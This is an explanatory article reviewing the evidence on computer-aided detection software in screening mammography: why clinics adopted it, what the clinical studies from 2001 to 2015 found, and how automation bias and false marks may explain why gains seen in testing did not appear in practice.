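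Radiologists feared being sued over a missed cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks high road marketing CAD device* put the average judgment at $300,000. Peter Shile, who worked at a breast centre in Illinois, told AuntMinnie that not using CAD would become as hard to justify as reading films without a magnifying glass. Later, Diagnostic Imaging's *Legal ramifications computer aided detection mammography* raised the question of whether CAD was becoming the legal standard of care. If it was, each clinic that bought CAD increased the legal risk for clinics without it, whether or not the software found more cancers. The evidence that fear of lawsuits drove adoption is mostly opinion from radiologists and the trade press, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered compared with the fee. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Fenton attributed the rapid uptake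 to Medicare's payment and to radiologists' concern about missing cancers, which need not be a fear of lawsuits.

### Does adoption show that CAD worked?

There is a reasonable argument that it does. Radiologists are trained to judge images, and those who used CAD saw its marks beside their own readings many times a day. They knew their patients and equipment better than any outside researcher. Many were sceptical at first. They had good reason to resent software that produced hundreds of false marks for every true one, and they could have stopped using it. But the share of digital facilities with CAD stayed above 90% for eight years, even after several large studies had found no benefit. Keen and colleagues had expected those studies to reduce use. One explanation they offered was that radiologists found the software helpful for microcalcifications, which it did mark very reliably.

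This argument is weak because radiologists could hardly tell from experience whether CAD helped. Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year. About ten of the women have cancer, and the radiologist finds eight of those cancers unaided. If the FDA's 1998 figures were right, CAD would help find about four more cancers every five years, while making some 20,000 false marks. By chance alone, the radiologist might find five cancers one year and eleven the next, which would hide an average gain of less than one a year. Reading the mammograms for the trial described earlier, with 400,000 women in each group, would take this radiologist 200 years with CAD and another 200 without it.

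Radiologists could judge the software by individual cases instead of yearly totals, but its successes were much easier to see than its failures. Because they read each mammogram before seeing the marks, they could notice when a mark drew their attention to a cancer they had overlooked, and such cases were memorable. They could not know, however, whether they would have caught the same cancer by reading more carefully the first time, with no software to fall back on. If a radiologist dismissed a real cancer because the software had not marked it, the mistake came to light months later, possibly at another hospital.

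The marks could also reassure radiologists without being useful. When the software correctly marked a cancer, the radiologist had usually already found it, so the mark often seemed to confirm a correct judgement. In the 2010 study, CAD made radiologists more confident in 14% of cases and less confident in 8%, though it rarely changed their conclusion.

Expertise in reading images also doesn't guarantee that a radiologist understands what a CAD result means. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested 28 radiologists at two annual conferences. Each radiologist learned how common cancer was, how often an imaginary CAD system detected it, how often the system raised a false alarm, and whether it had judged a particular mammogram positive, then estimated the chance of cancer. With a cancer rate of 5 in 1,000, a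 system that catches 95% of cancers and a false alarm rate of 5%, the correct answer after a positive result is about 9%. Across all the combinations, their estimates were too high by 30 percentage points on average. They gave too little weight to how rare cancer was. Only three of the 28 specialised in mammography, and none saw an actual image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would act in a clinic, but it casts doubt on whether radiologists could work out the value of CAD from daily use.

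The extra payment ended in January 2017, when new billing codes made CAD part of the price of a mammogram, so a clinic received the same amount with or without it. This could have been a useful test, but Keen's last count was in 2016. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, wrote that radiologists still read most American screening mammograms with CAD, but gave no count. Continued use would be weak evidence of benefit, and less informative than a sharp fall, because clinics already owned the software and could leave it running at almost no cost.

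Adoption is good evidence that a tool helps when:

- the people who choose it bear its cost, or at least earn nothing extra by using it
- they find out soon, and often, whether it was right
- they can give it up without losing income, replacing equipment or inviting a lawsuit
- they decide from their own results and not because everyone else has it.

Shile's magnifying glass meets these conditions fairly well. It is cheap, insurers pay no fee each time a radiologist uses it, and the radiologist can see at once whether the detail is clearer. Radiologists using CAD could tell on the first day whether the software was quick and whether the false marks were bearable, so wide use is some evidence on those points. But they could not see whether it found more cancers.

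CAD came closest to meeting the first condition between 1998 and early 2001, when clinics had to cover the cost themselves or charge their patients. Decisions to buy it depended more on what buyers thought the software was worth than they did in later years, and few clinics bought it. This doesn't prove it was useless, because the price was high, there was only one supplier, and the main studies were new or still to come.

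## What happened in ordinary clinics, 2001–2015

Radiologists could not tell from their own work whether CAD found more cancers, so researchers counted cancers and recalls among many thousands of women. They mostly used two designs. In a sequential study, the radiologist reads each mammogram and records a decision, then looks at CAD's marks and decides again. In a before-and-after study, researchers compare the mammograms a clinic read before and after it installed CAD. Sequential studies tended to find a benefit while before-and-after studies tended to find none, so much of the argument about CAD was over which design to trust.

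### Two early studies, two answers

In 2001, Freer and Ulissey, radiologists at a breast centre in Plano, Texas, that Freer directed, published a sequential study of 12,860 women. According to CancerNetwork, it was the largest clinical study of CAD up to then. They found 41 cancers on their first reading, without CAD, and eight more after looking at the CAD marks, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 150 more women, which is 19 for each additional cancer. The share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%, and the share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

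Freer told a conference that no other new technology had raised detection by 20% at one time. That figure was based on only eight cancers, and by a standard calculation the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 8% to 38%.

In 2004 David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues reported almost no change in cancer detection or recall rates when radiologists at an academic practice used CAD. The 24 radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They detected 3.49 cancers per 1,000 without CAD and 3.55 with it, and recalled 11.4% of the women in both periods. The seven busiest radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers with CAD, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

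The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the change in detection in Gur's study runs from a loss of 11% to a gain of 19%, so a true gain of about 10% would fit both sets of results. Anything else that changed at the practice between Gur's two study periods could also have hidden an effect of the software.

### Why reading twice flatters the software

In a sequential study, the same radiologist reads each mammogram without CAD and then with it, which helps make the comparison fair. The first reading may not be normal, though, because the radiologist knows a second look is coming. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, preferred sequential studies but acknowledged this problem in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). He said that radiologists in a busy clinic may give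 the mammogram a cursory reading, look at CAD's marks, and only then do the real reading.

Suppose a radiologist would find 84 of 100 cancers without CAD. Knowing that the software will mark the images afterwards, the same radiologist finds only 78 on the first reading, then reaches 84 after checking the marks. The study would record a gain of 8%, although the women are no better off than without the software.

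The design also cannot show that the software reduces cancer detection, because under the FDA's instructions the software's marks can only add recalls. If a radiologist notices a cancer simply by looking at the film again, that detection is still counted as a benefit of the software.

Nishikawa also described a possible bias in the other direction, in which radiologists who plan to publish their results read extra carefully at first so that the software does not find something they missed. He said the published studies did not show which effect was at work. He praised a British study by Gilbert and colleagues in which the radiologists knew the software would show them nothing in a small share of cases, which gave them a reason to take the first reading seriously.

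*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* describes the crossover design as the most valid for tests on stored images. In this design, radiologists read the images with the software in one session and without it in another. The sequential design is quicker and cheaper but may be biased.

Several groups repeated the sequential design in clinics. Morton, Whaley and colleagues used it on 21,349 mammograms in *Screening mammograms*. Nishikawa pooled seven large sequential studies and found that CAD increased sensitivity by 9.3% and the recall rate by 12.4%. For the 10,000 women in the earlier example, this would mean about four more cancers found and about 116 more recalls, or 29 recalls for each additional cancer. Many doctors would accept that exchange if the first readings, made without CAD, were done as usual.

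### The 2007 study of 43 facilities

In April 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a much larger study of community practice in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used records from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, covering 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. They linked these records to cancer registries, so they could also count the cancers radiologists had missed. Seven of the facilities installed the ImageChecker during the study.

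| | 36 facilities without CAD | Seven facilities before CAD | Seven facilities after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
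| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.71 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

At the seven facilities, specificity fell and recalls and biopsies rose by much more than chance could explain. The changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers detected could easily have been due to chance. For every 10,000 women screened, CAD was associated with about 300 more recalls of healthy women and 29 more biopsies, while the number of cancers detected barely changed.

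Fenton and colleagues estimated that clinics recalled about 157 women and performed 15 biopsies because of CAD for each additional cancer found. These estimates favor the software, since they match what one gets by treating the rise in sensitivity, from 80.4% to 84.0%, as real. Using the detection rates instead gives about 600 recalls for each additional cancer. Even 157 is eight times the figure from Freer and Ulissey's study.

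The share of detected cancers that were DCIS also rose, from 28.1% to 37.4%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The seven facilities found about 13 more cases of DCIS and 11 fewer invasive cancers than expected from their earlier rates.

The most damaging result was a drop in the area under the ROC curve, which the researchers estimated at 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it across all 43 facilities, after adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and clinics. If this is right, radiologists with CAD were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more cautious.

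But the unadjusted figures for the seven facilities don't show such a loss. On the usual bell-curve model, the sensitivity and specificity before CAD correspond to an area under the ROC curve of 0.936, and those after CAD to 0.934. That is what one would expect if the radiologists had simply begun to recall more women. The evidence that CAD lowered accuracy therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustment and on at most 156 cancers, and it is much weaker than the evidence that CAD increased recalls and biopsies.

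### The objections to the 2007 study

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) collected responses from radiologists and from Hologic, which by then owned R2. Andy Smith of Hologic said that "virtually none" of the conclusions were statistically significant. He was wrong about specificity, recalls and biopsies, but his criticism was fair for cancer detection. Only 7% of the mammograms in the study were read with CAD, and the confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77% to 89%. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that the numbers were small and called for larger studies.

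Stamatia Destounis, of a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, objected that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and their patients were at lower risk. This matters when comparing the seven facilities that adopted CAD with the other 36, but not much when comparing the seven before and after CAD, because their patients and radiologists changed little. The seven also began with a lower recall rate than the other 36 and ended with a higher one, so the rise was not just a drift towards the average.

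She also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, and that a learning period that long would itself be important. Excluding the first three months did not substantively change the results, and the researchers found no sign that the effects faded over time.

The disagreement about DCIS was harder to settle. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, saw the rise in DCIS as a benefit because he thought most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive. Fenton answered that many such tumours might grow so slowly that no doctor would ever diagnose them, or that ordinary mammography would find them at an early invasive stage anyway. The study followed women for only a year after each mammogram, which was too short to show who was right. The increase in DCIS probably reflected both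 some lives saved and some unnecessary treatment.

Tommy Cupples, who had run his own study of CAD, objected that the researchers had not measured the size or stage of the tumours. Fenton agreed that this needed study and included it in his next project.

One of Fenton's co-authors, Carl D'Orsi of Emory University, was a paid adviser to R2 and owned a stake in it. He had also co-written the study by Warren Burhenne and colleagues that R2 used to promote the ImageChecker. He did not reject the new results, attributed the drop in accuracy to the large number of false marks, and said that radiologists must use CAD as it was designed.

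Other specialists expected the technology to recover. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued that CAD would become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected problems. In an editorial published with Fenton's paper, Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center recommended larger controlled studies that would measure deaths, but predicted that new technology might soon make their results obsolete.

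### A British trial with a different comparison

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (October 2008) reports a favourable result from CADET II, the best-known randomised trial of screening CAD. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres. Of every 30 women, one had her mammogram read by two readers, one by a single reader with CAD, and 28 by both methods. The large third group allowed the researchers to compare the methods on the same mammograms.

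Women in this group had 227 cancers. Two readers found 199 of them, and a single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference of about 50 more recalls per 10,000 women. The tumours found only by two readers did not differ significantly in pathology from those found only by a single reader with CAD.

CADET II suggested that European programmes already using two readers could do as well with one reader and CAD, though with somewhat more recalls. American clinics, however, usually had one reader both before and after buying CAD. They needed to know whether a radiologist does better with CAD than without it, and the trial could not answer this because no group had a single reader without CAD.

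Two readers generally find more cancers than one, so a reader with CAD who matches two readers probably finds more than a reader alone, as the trial's report suggested. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that CAD can help a single reader under trial conditions. It is weaker evidence about American clinics, where radiologists recalled two or three times as many women and worked without the trial's rules.

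An American study published the same year came closer to the right comparison. Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms at his own practice, Charlotte Radiology. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) reported that a single reader with CAD had a 9% gain in sensitivity over a single reader alone, but also a higher recall rate. Compared with two readers, the single reader with CAD was more sensitive and recalled fewer women. This is the best evidence for CAD from an American clinic, but it comes from one practice, and the mammograms read with CAD came from different women than those read without it.

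### 1.6 million film mammograms

Fenton and colleagues published their larger study in July 2011. It covered 684,956 women, who had more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of about 28 months. Of the 7,722 women with cancer, 1,013 had a mammogram read with CAD, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. That was more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

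At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both changes were in the same direction as in the 2007 study, but the fall in specificity was a sixth as large. Sensitivity did not clearly change.

This time the researchers also measured the tumours. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, gives the figures:

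| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Invasive cancers at stage I | 60% | 58% |
| Average size of invasive tumours | 18.6 mm | 19.4 mm |
| Invasive cancers with no spread to lymph nodes | 73% | 74% |

CAD probably did not cause the fall in the number of cancers detected. The researchers compared the odds of detecting a cancer with and without CAD, adjusting for the year of the mammogram, the women's use of hormone therapy and other differences. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The odds ratio was 0.97 for finding an invasive cancer at stage I instead of a later stage, and 0.92 for finding it at 15 millimetres or smaller. Both results were slightly worse with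 CAD, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The study included no digital mammograms, although clinics were quickly moving to digital machines by 2011. The researchers also assumed that a facility used CAD on every mammogram once it had installed the software. If some radiologists left it off, the study would have underestimated both CAD's benefits and its harms.

A 2013 study of Medicare records by Fenton's team was slightly more favorable to CAD. It covered 409,459 mammograms from 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 between 2001 and 2006. The ASCO Post reported that women screened with CAD had 17% more diagnoses of DCIS and 6% more diagnoses of early-stage invasive cancer. Among women without cancer, those screened with CAD had 19% more follow-up imaging and 10% more biopsies. According to AuntMinnie, the total number of invasive cancers did not differ, and later-stage cancers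 were slightly less common with CAD. CAD may therefore have led to earlier diagnosis of a few invasive cancers in older women, but the increase in DCIS was not matched by a fall in invasive cancer, at least over these years.

### Could the large studies have missed a benefit?

Nishikawa argued that researchers should not use before-and-after studies to judge CAD at all. A cancer that a radiologist misses this year can usually be found next year, so a better tool helps radiologists find cancers earlier but has little effect on the number they find each year. In his simple model, 100 new cancers appear each year. Radiologists miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, and they find every missed cancer at the next year's screen.

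| | New cancers | Left from the year before | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year without CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Later years with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100. But each year, ten women learn of their cancer a year earlier than they would have, and earlier diagnosis is the purpose of screening.

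Levman (2013) made a similar argument about sensitivity in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. Suppose a screening centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women learn that they have cancer after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. If the centre then installs CAD and finds 100 more tumours, which it would otherwise have found at the next screen, its measured sensitivity rises to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%.

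The centre found 12.5% more cancers, but measured sensitivity rose by less than two percentage points because nobody had counted the 100 extra tumours as missed before CAD arrived. The women had a negative mammogram and no diagnosis before their next screen, so researchers recorded them as healthy. If researchers had counted those tumours, the original sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the gain about nine points.

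Both arguments are arithmetically sound. Together they imply that after the first round of screening with CAD, a real benefit might not appear in either the detection rate or the measured sensitivity. Levman listed seven studies that compared separate groups of women, and judged that his argument substantially affected only Fenton's studies of 2007 and 2011. But he also concluded that CAD was helping radiologists, which does not follow. His argument shows how researchers could have missed a benefit, but it isn't evidence that there was one.

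The argument is also weaker for the 2007 study than for later ones. The seven facilities used CAD for 124 months in total and none for more than 25, so at least half of those months fell within a facility's first year with the software, when Nishikawa's model predicts a rise in detection. Detection rose by about 1%, but the study included so few cancers that it could easily have missed a real increase.

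Neither argument accounts for the extra recalls and biopsies. Both critics agreed that earlier diagnosis should show up as smaller tumours at an earlier stage. The 2011 study found no such improvement, and the Medicare study found a small one. If CAD had brought forward the diagnosis of 10% of cancers by a year, as in Nishikawa's model, at least the larger of these studies would probably have shown a clearer sign of it, although neither could rule out a modest effect.

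### The 2015 study of digital mammograms

Constance Lehman and colleagues answered several of the earlier objections in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in September 2015. They studied digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. Among the women screened, 3,159 had cancer. A summary by the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2015), where some of the researchers worked, reported that CAD had improved no measure of accuracy, overall or in various subgroups of women.

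| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference for DCIS was statistically significant. The researchers repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of using CAD, to allow for learning, and found the same thing.

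The researchers then looked at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without it, often because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between users and non-users. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The odds that they caught a cancer were about half as high when they used the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

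This result attracted attention because it suggested that CAD made radiologists miss cancers. It should be interpreted cautiously, as the researchers themselves wrote. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among these women as among the others screened without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38. The finding thus depends on a difference of roughly 14 cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is very close to 1.

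The women in the two groups also differed. Of those screened with CAD, 83% were non-Hispanic white, compared with 49% of those screened without it, and 73% had had a mammogram about a year before, compared with 58%. Cancer is harder to detect soon after a previous mammogram because tumours have had less time to grow. The gap in overall sensitivity did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for time since the last mammogram, age and ethnicity. But they could not rule out that clinics had used CAD more often for difficult mammograms.

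### What survives the disagreement

Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that CAD harmed specificity and had no clear effect on sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues found no effect on specificity and a possible harm to sensitivity. A defender of CAD could reasonably say that if the harm changes from one study to the next, it may not be real. The main comparisons of separate groups of women line up as follows, leaving out Gromet's:

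| Study | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity | Invasive cancers detected | DCIS detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | Recall rate unchanged | Not measured | All cancers: unchanged | Not separated |
| Fenton, 2007 | 3 points more | Higher, within chance | Lower, within chance | 34% more, within chance |
| Fenton, 2011 | 0.5 points more | No clear change | No gain | Slightly more, within chance |
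| Fenton, 2013 | More imaging and biopsies | Not measured | Total unchanged, slightly earlier stage | 17% more |
| Lehman, 2015 | No difference | Lower, within chance | No difference | About 25% more |

The fall in specificity became smaller in each of Fenton's studies that measured it and had disappeared by Lehman's. This could be because newer software made fewer false marks or because radiologists got better at ignoring them. The harm found in 2007 was probably real for those clinics, but it is not a good estimate of CAD's effect in later years. The loss of sensitivity found in 2015 appeared clearly only in a subgroup, and no earlier study had found it, so it is a reason for concern but far from proof that CAD made radiologists miss cancers.

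Two findings are much more reliable. None of these studies found that radiologists detected more invasive cancers with CAD. All four that counted DCIS separately found more of it with CAD, although the increase could have been due to chance in two of them. This pattern fits the software's strength in detecting microcalcifications.

The 2015 study was also large enough to put an upper bound on CAD's plausible benefit. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, CAD would have raised sensitivity from 87.3% to about 88.3%, whereas the FDA's 1998 announcement had described a gain of almost eight points. For interval cancers, the results were consistent with a reduction of at most 13%.

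Levman's objection applies here too, since many of the radiologists had used CAD for years, and the researchers did not report the size or stage of the tumours. CAD may have helped radiologists find some cancers one screen earlier. But these results are very hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the one the FDA announced, if the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light between screens.

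### The call to end the payment

Lehman and colleagues questioned why insurers should keep paying extra for a technology with no established benefit to women. In an editorial published with the study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, *Editorial responds to study finding computed-aided detection did not improve*, 2015). He addressed his demand to Congress because the payment was written into law. He added that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice and justify their cost (MDedge, *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*).

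Lehman accepted that clinics might keep the software. Some might find that it speeds up reading, she said in HealthDay's *Computer-aided mammograms may not be worth the cost*, but that was an administrative matter and patients should not pay for it.

CAD's defenders had made their main arguments four years earlier, in response to Fenton's 2011 study. Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* quoted Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, who conceded that CAD was imperfect but said the study's biggest problem was its old data. He found it "hard to believe" that the average radiologist did not benefit from current software. Bonnie Rush, a consultant in San Diego, made the same point about film and added that some radiologists misused CAD by looking at the marks before the images.

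The 2015 study weakened the reply about film because all its mammograms were digital. Specificity no longer fell, which Rush might have predicted, but detection did not improve either. Linver's complaint about old data still applied, since the newest mammograms were six years old when the study appeared. The same complaint will apply to almost any study that has to wait for outcomes, so if evidence about one version is never applied to the next, no study can ever count against the product.

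As for misuse, Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh took the 2011 results as a warning that radiologists might be getting complacent. She may well be right, but the radiologists in these studies were reading mammograms as they normally did. Any benefit that depends on better habits than most clinics have was not reaching Medicare's patients.

In 2011, Donald Berry, a statistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, accepted that the software might improve, but he wanted developers to improve it in experiments, "not while exposing millions of women" to something that might do more harm than good. Fenton similarly held that large studies should come before broad investment, but that rule would have been hard to apply to studies like these. Lehman and colleagues could examine half a million CAD mammograms only because clinics had already bought the software and insurers had paid for it.

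## Why gains in testing did not appear in practice

In the companies' tests, screening CAD marked 63% to 77% of the cancers that radiologists had missed and that experts thought worth a recall. In the 2015 study of ordinary clinics, the data were consistent with a gain in sensitivity of at most about one percentage point. Nishikawa and Levman argued that earlier diagnosis can be almost invisible in yearly counts, so measurement may explain part of the gap. A large difference remains. Most of the proposed explanations for it concern how radiologists used the marks, and laboratory evidence supports several of them.

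### How rarely a mark is useful

MammoReader placed about 3.3 false marks on each normal examination, or about 3,300 for every 1,000 women screened. About five of these women would have cancer. By the FDA's 1998 estimate, the radiologist would find four of the cancers unaided and miss one. If the software marks 70% of missed cancers, it makes about 4,700 false marks for every mark that could change the outcome. A radiologist who reads 40 mammograms a day would see about 130 false marks daily and one useful mark every seven weeks.

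Fenton and colleagues cited a lower estimate of nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one, for software that makes two false marks per examination and helps find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The ratio in the Swedish review, 400 to one, is lower still because it also counts marks on cancers the radiologist has already found as true.

The rarity of cancer can reduce sensitivity if thousands of useless marks change how radiologists respond to a useful one. If they judged every mark purely on the image, they would catch the same share of otherwise missed cancers whether cancer was common or rare.

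### Correct marks that radiologists dismissed

In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues gave eight radiologists 300 film examinations to read with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Of these, 66 showed a cancer that a radiologist had missed in the clinic, and the other 234 were normal. CAD increased sensitivity by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%, but the radiologists ignored 71% of its correct marks.

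This result greatly reduces the benefit that R2's main study had suggested. Warren Burhenne and colleagues counted all 89 correct marks as cancers caught, a 77% cut in the miss rate. If radiologists had acted on only 29% of those marks, they would have caught 26 of the 115 missed cancers, a cut of about 22%. Even that estimate may be too high, because more than a fifth of the examinations in Nishikawa's test contained a cancer. At MammoReader's mark rate, a set like that would have roughly 20 false marks for each useful one, compared with thousands in actual screening.

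Radiologists can probably recognise and dismiss most false marks easily, which is why Muralidhar and colleagues saw little harm in them. However, a cancer that one radiologist has already overlooked often resembles normal tissue, so radiologists who get used to dismissing marks quickly are likely to dismiss some correct ones too. Nishikawa and colleagues showed that radiologists dismissed correct marks, but did not show that false marks were the cause. To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of false marks while keeping the cancers the same.

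Poor reasoning about probability doesn't explain the dismissals either. The radiologists Branch and colleagues tested overestimated the chance of cancer after a positive CAD result, which should make people follow marks too readily. Some gave a chance above zero even when an imaginary system that never missed a cancer had found nothing. In a second experiment, 25 people with no professional training recalled 83% of imaginary patients after a positive result and 38% after a negative one, and their decisions closely followed their estimates of the chance of cancer. Nobody in either experiment saw a mammogram. Radiologists who dismiss a correct mark are therefore probably reacting to the image or to their experience of false marks, rather than underestimating what a positive result means.

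How software presents its findings also matters. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that showed a finding only when the reader asked about that spot. Four screening radiologists and five other readers examined 120 cases, 40 of which contained a mass that the original screening had missed. Their sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it. The software cannot draw attention to spots that readers overlook, so the gain must have come from better judgement of spots they had already noticed.

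Evidence from a screening trial of nearly 55,000 women suggests that greater accuracy does not automatically earn an algorithm more trust. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than a modern AI system's, although the AI detected more cancers.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

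Radiologists can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. In mammography, a radiologist might search less carefully, or dismiss their own suspicion, because the software has marked nothing.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found this effect almost by accident. An earlier British trial had asked 50 professionals to read 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker and found no significant difference. To study what happened when the software failed, Alberdi's team assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had left unmarked or marked only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the trial examined these cases with CAD. Their sensitivity was so low that the researchers asked 19 other professionals to read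 the same films without CAD.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. When they were excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, still a significant difference.

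The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers and also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap between the groups was much larger for unmarked cancers (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points), which general reluctance doesn't easily explain. The test set also exaggerated the overall harm, because the software had failed on two-thirds of its cancers, compared with about 30% in the original trial.

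Taplin and colleagues (2006) tested computer-aided detection (CAD) software with 19 radiologists and 341 mammograms, as reported in Patient Care. Of the cancers with a visible mass that the software marked, radiologists found 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. Of those the software did not mark, they found 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it.

These results imply that if the software marks a share *p* of cancers, radiologists' sensitivity changes by 0.4*p* − 7.3(1 − *p*) percentage points, so the software has to mark about 95% of cancers to avoid lowering it. R2 reported that version 2.2 marked 86% of masses, which would mean a loss of about 0.7 points. The exact figure is uncertain because a gain of 0.4 points is too small to measure well, but software that marks most cancers can still fail to improve radiologists' sensitivity.

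Taplin's figures also show that radiologists and the software tended to miss the same cancers, since radiologists working alone found far fewer of the cancers that the software did not mark. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) found the same overlap in a reanalysis of the British trial. The software had correctly marked 82% of the 45 easier cancers but only 27% of the 15 that at least half the readers missed.

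They then looked for effects that the trial's average might have hidden. They scored each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more readings in which a cancer was recalled. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the difficult cancers by 14.5 points, or roughly 13 fewer such readings.

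The second result is fragile. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the top group had only six readers. Readers selected for a high score also tend to score lower next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. They are right more generally that an average effect of zero can mean either that software has no effect or that it helps with some cancers and harms with others.

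Newer AI has produced similar results. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the full results, published in July 2026. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 normal cases that the AI had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers were not just following the AI's suggestions. Both changes could partly reflect a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round.

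The eye movements help to show whether readers searched less or changed their minds. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These reductions of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Many readers probably looked at the cancer but, without an AI mark to support them, decided it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suspected something similar in 2004.

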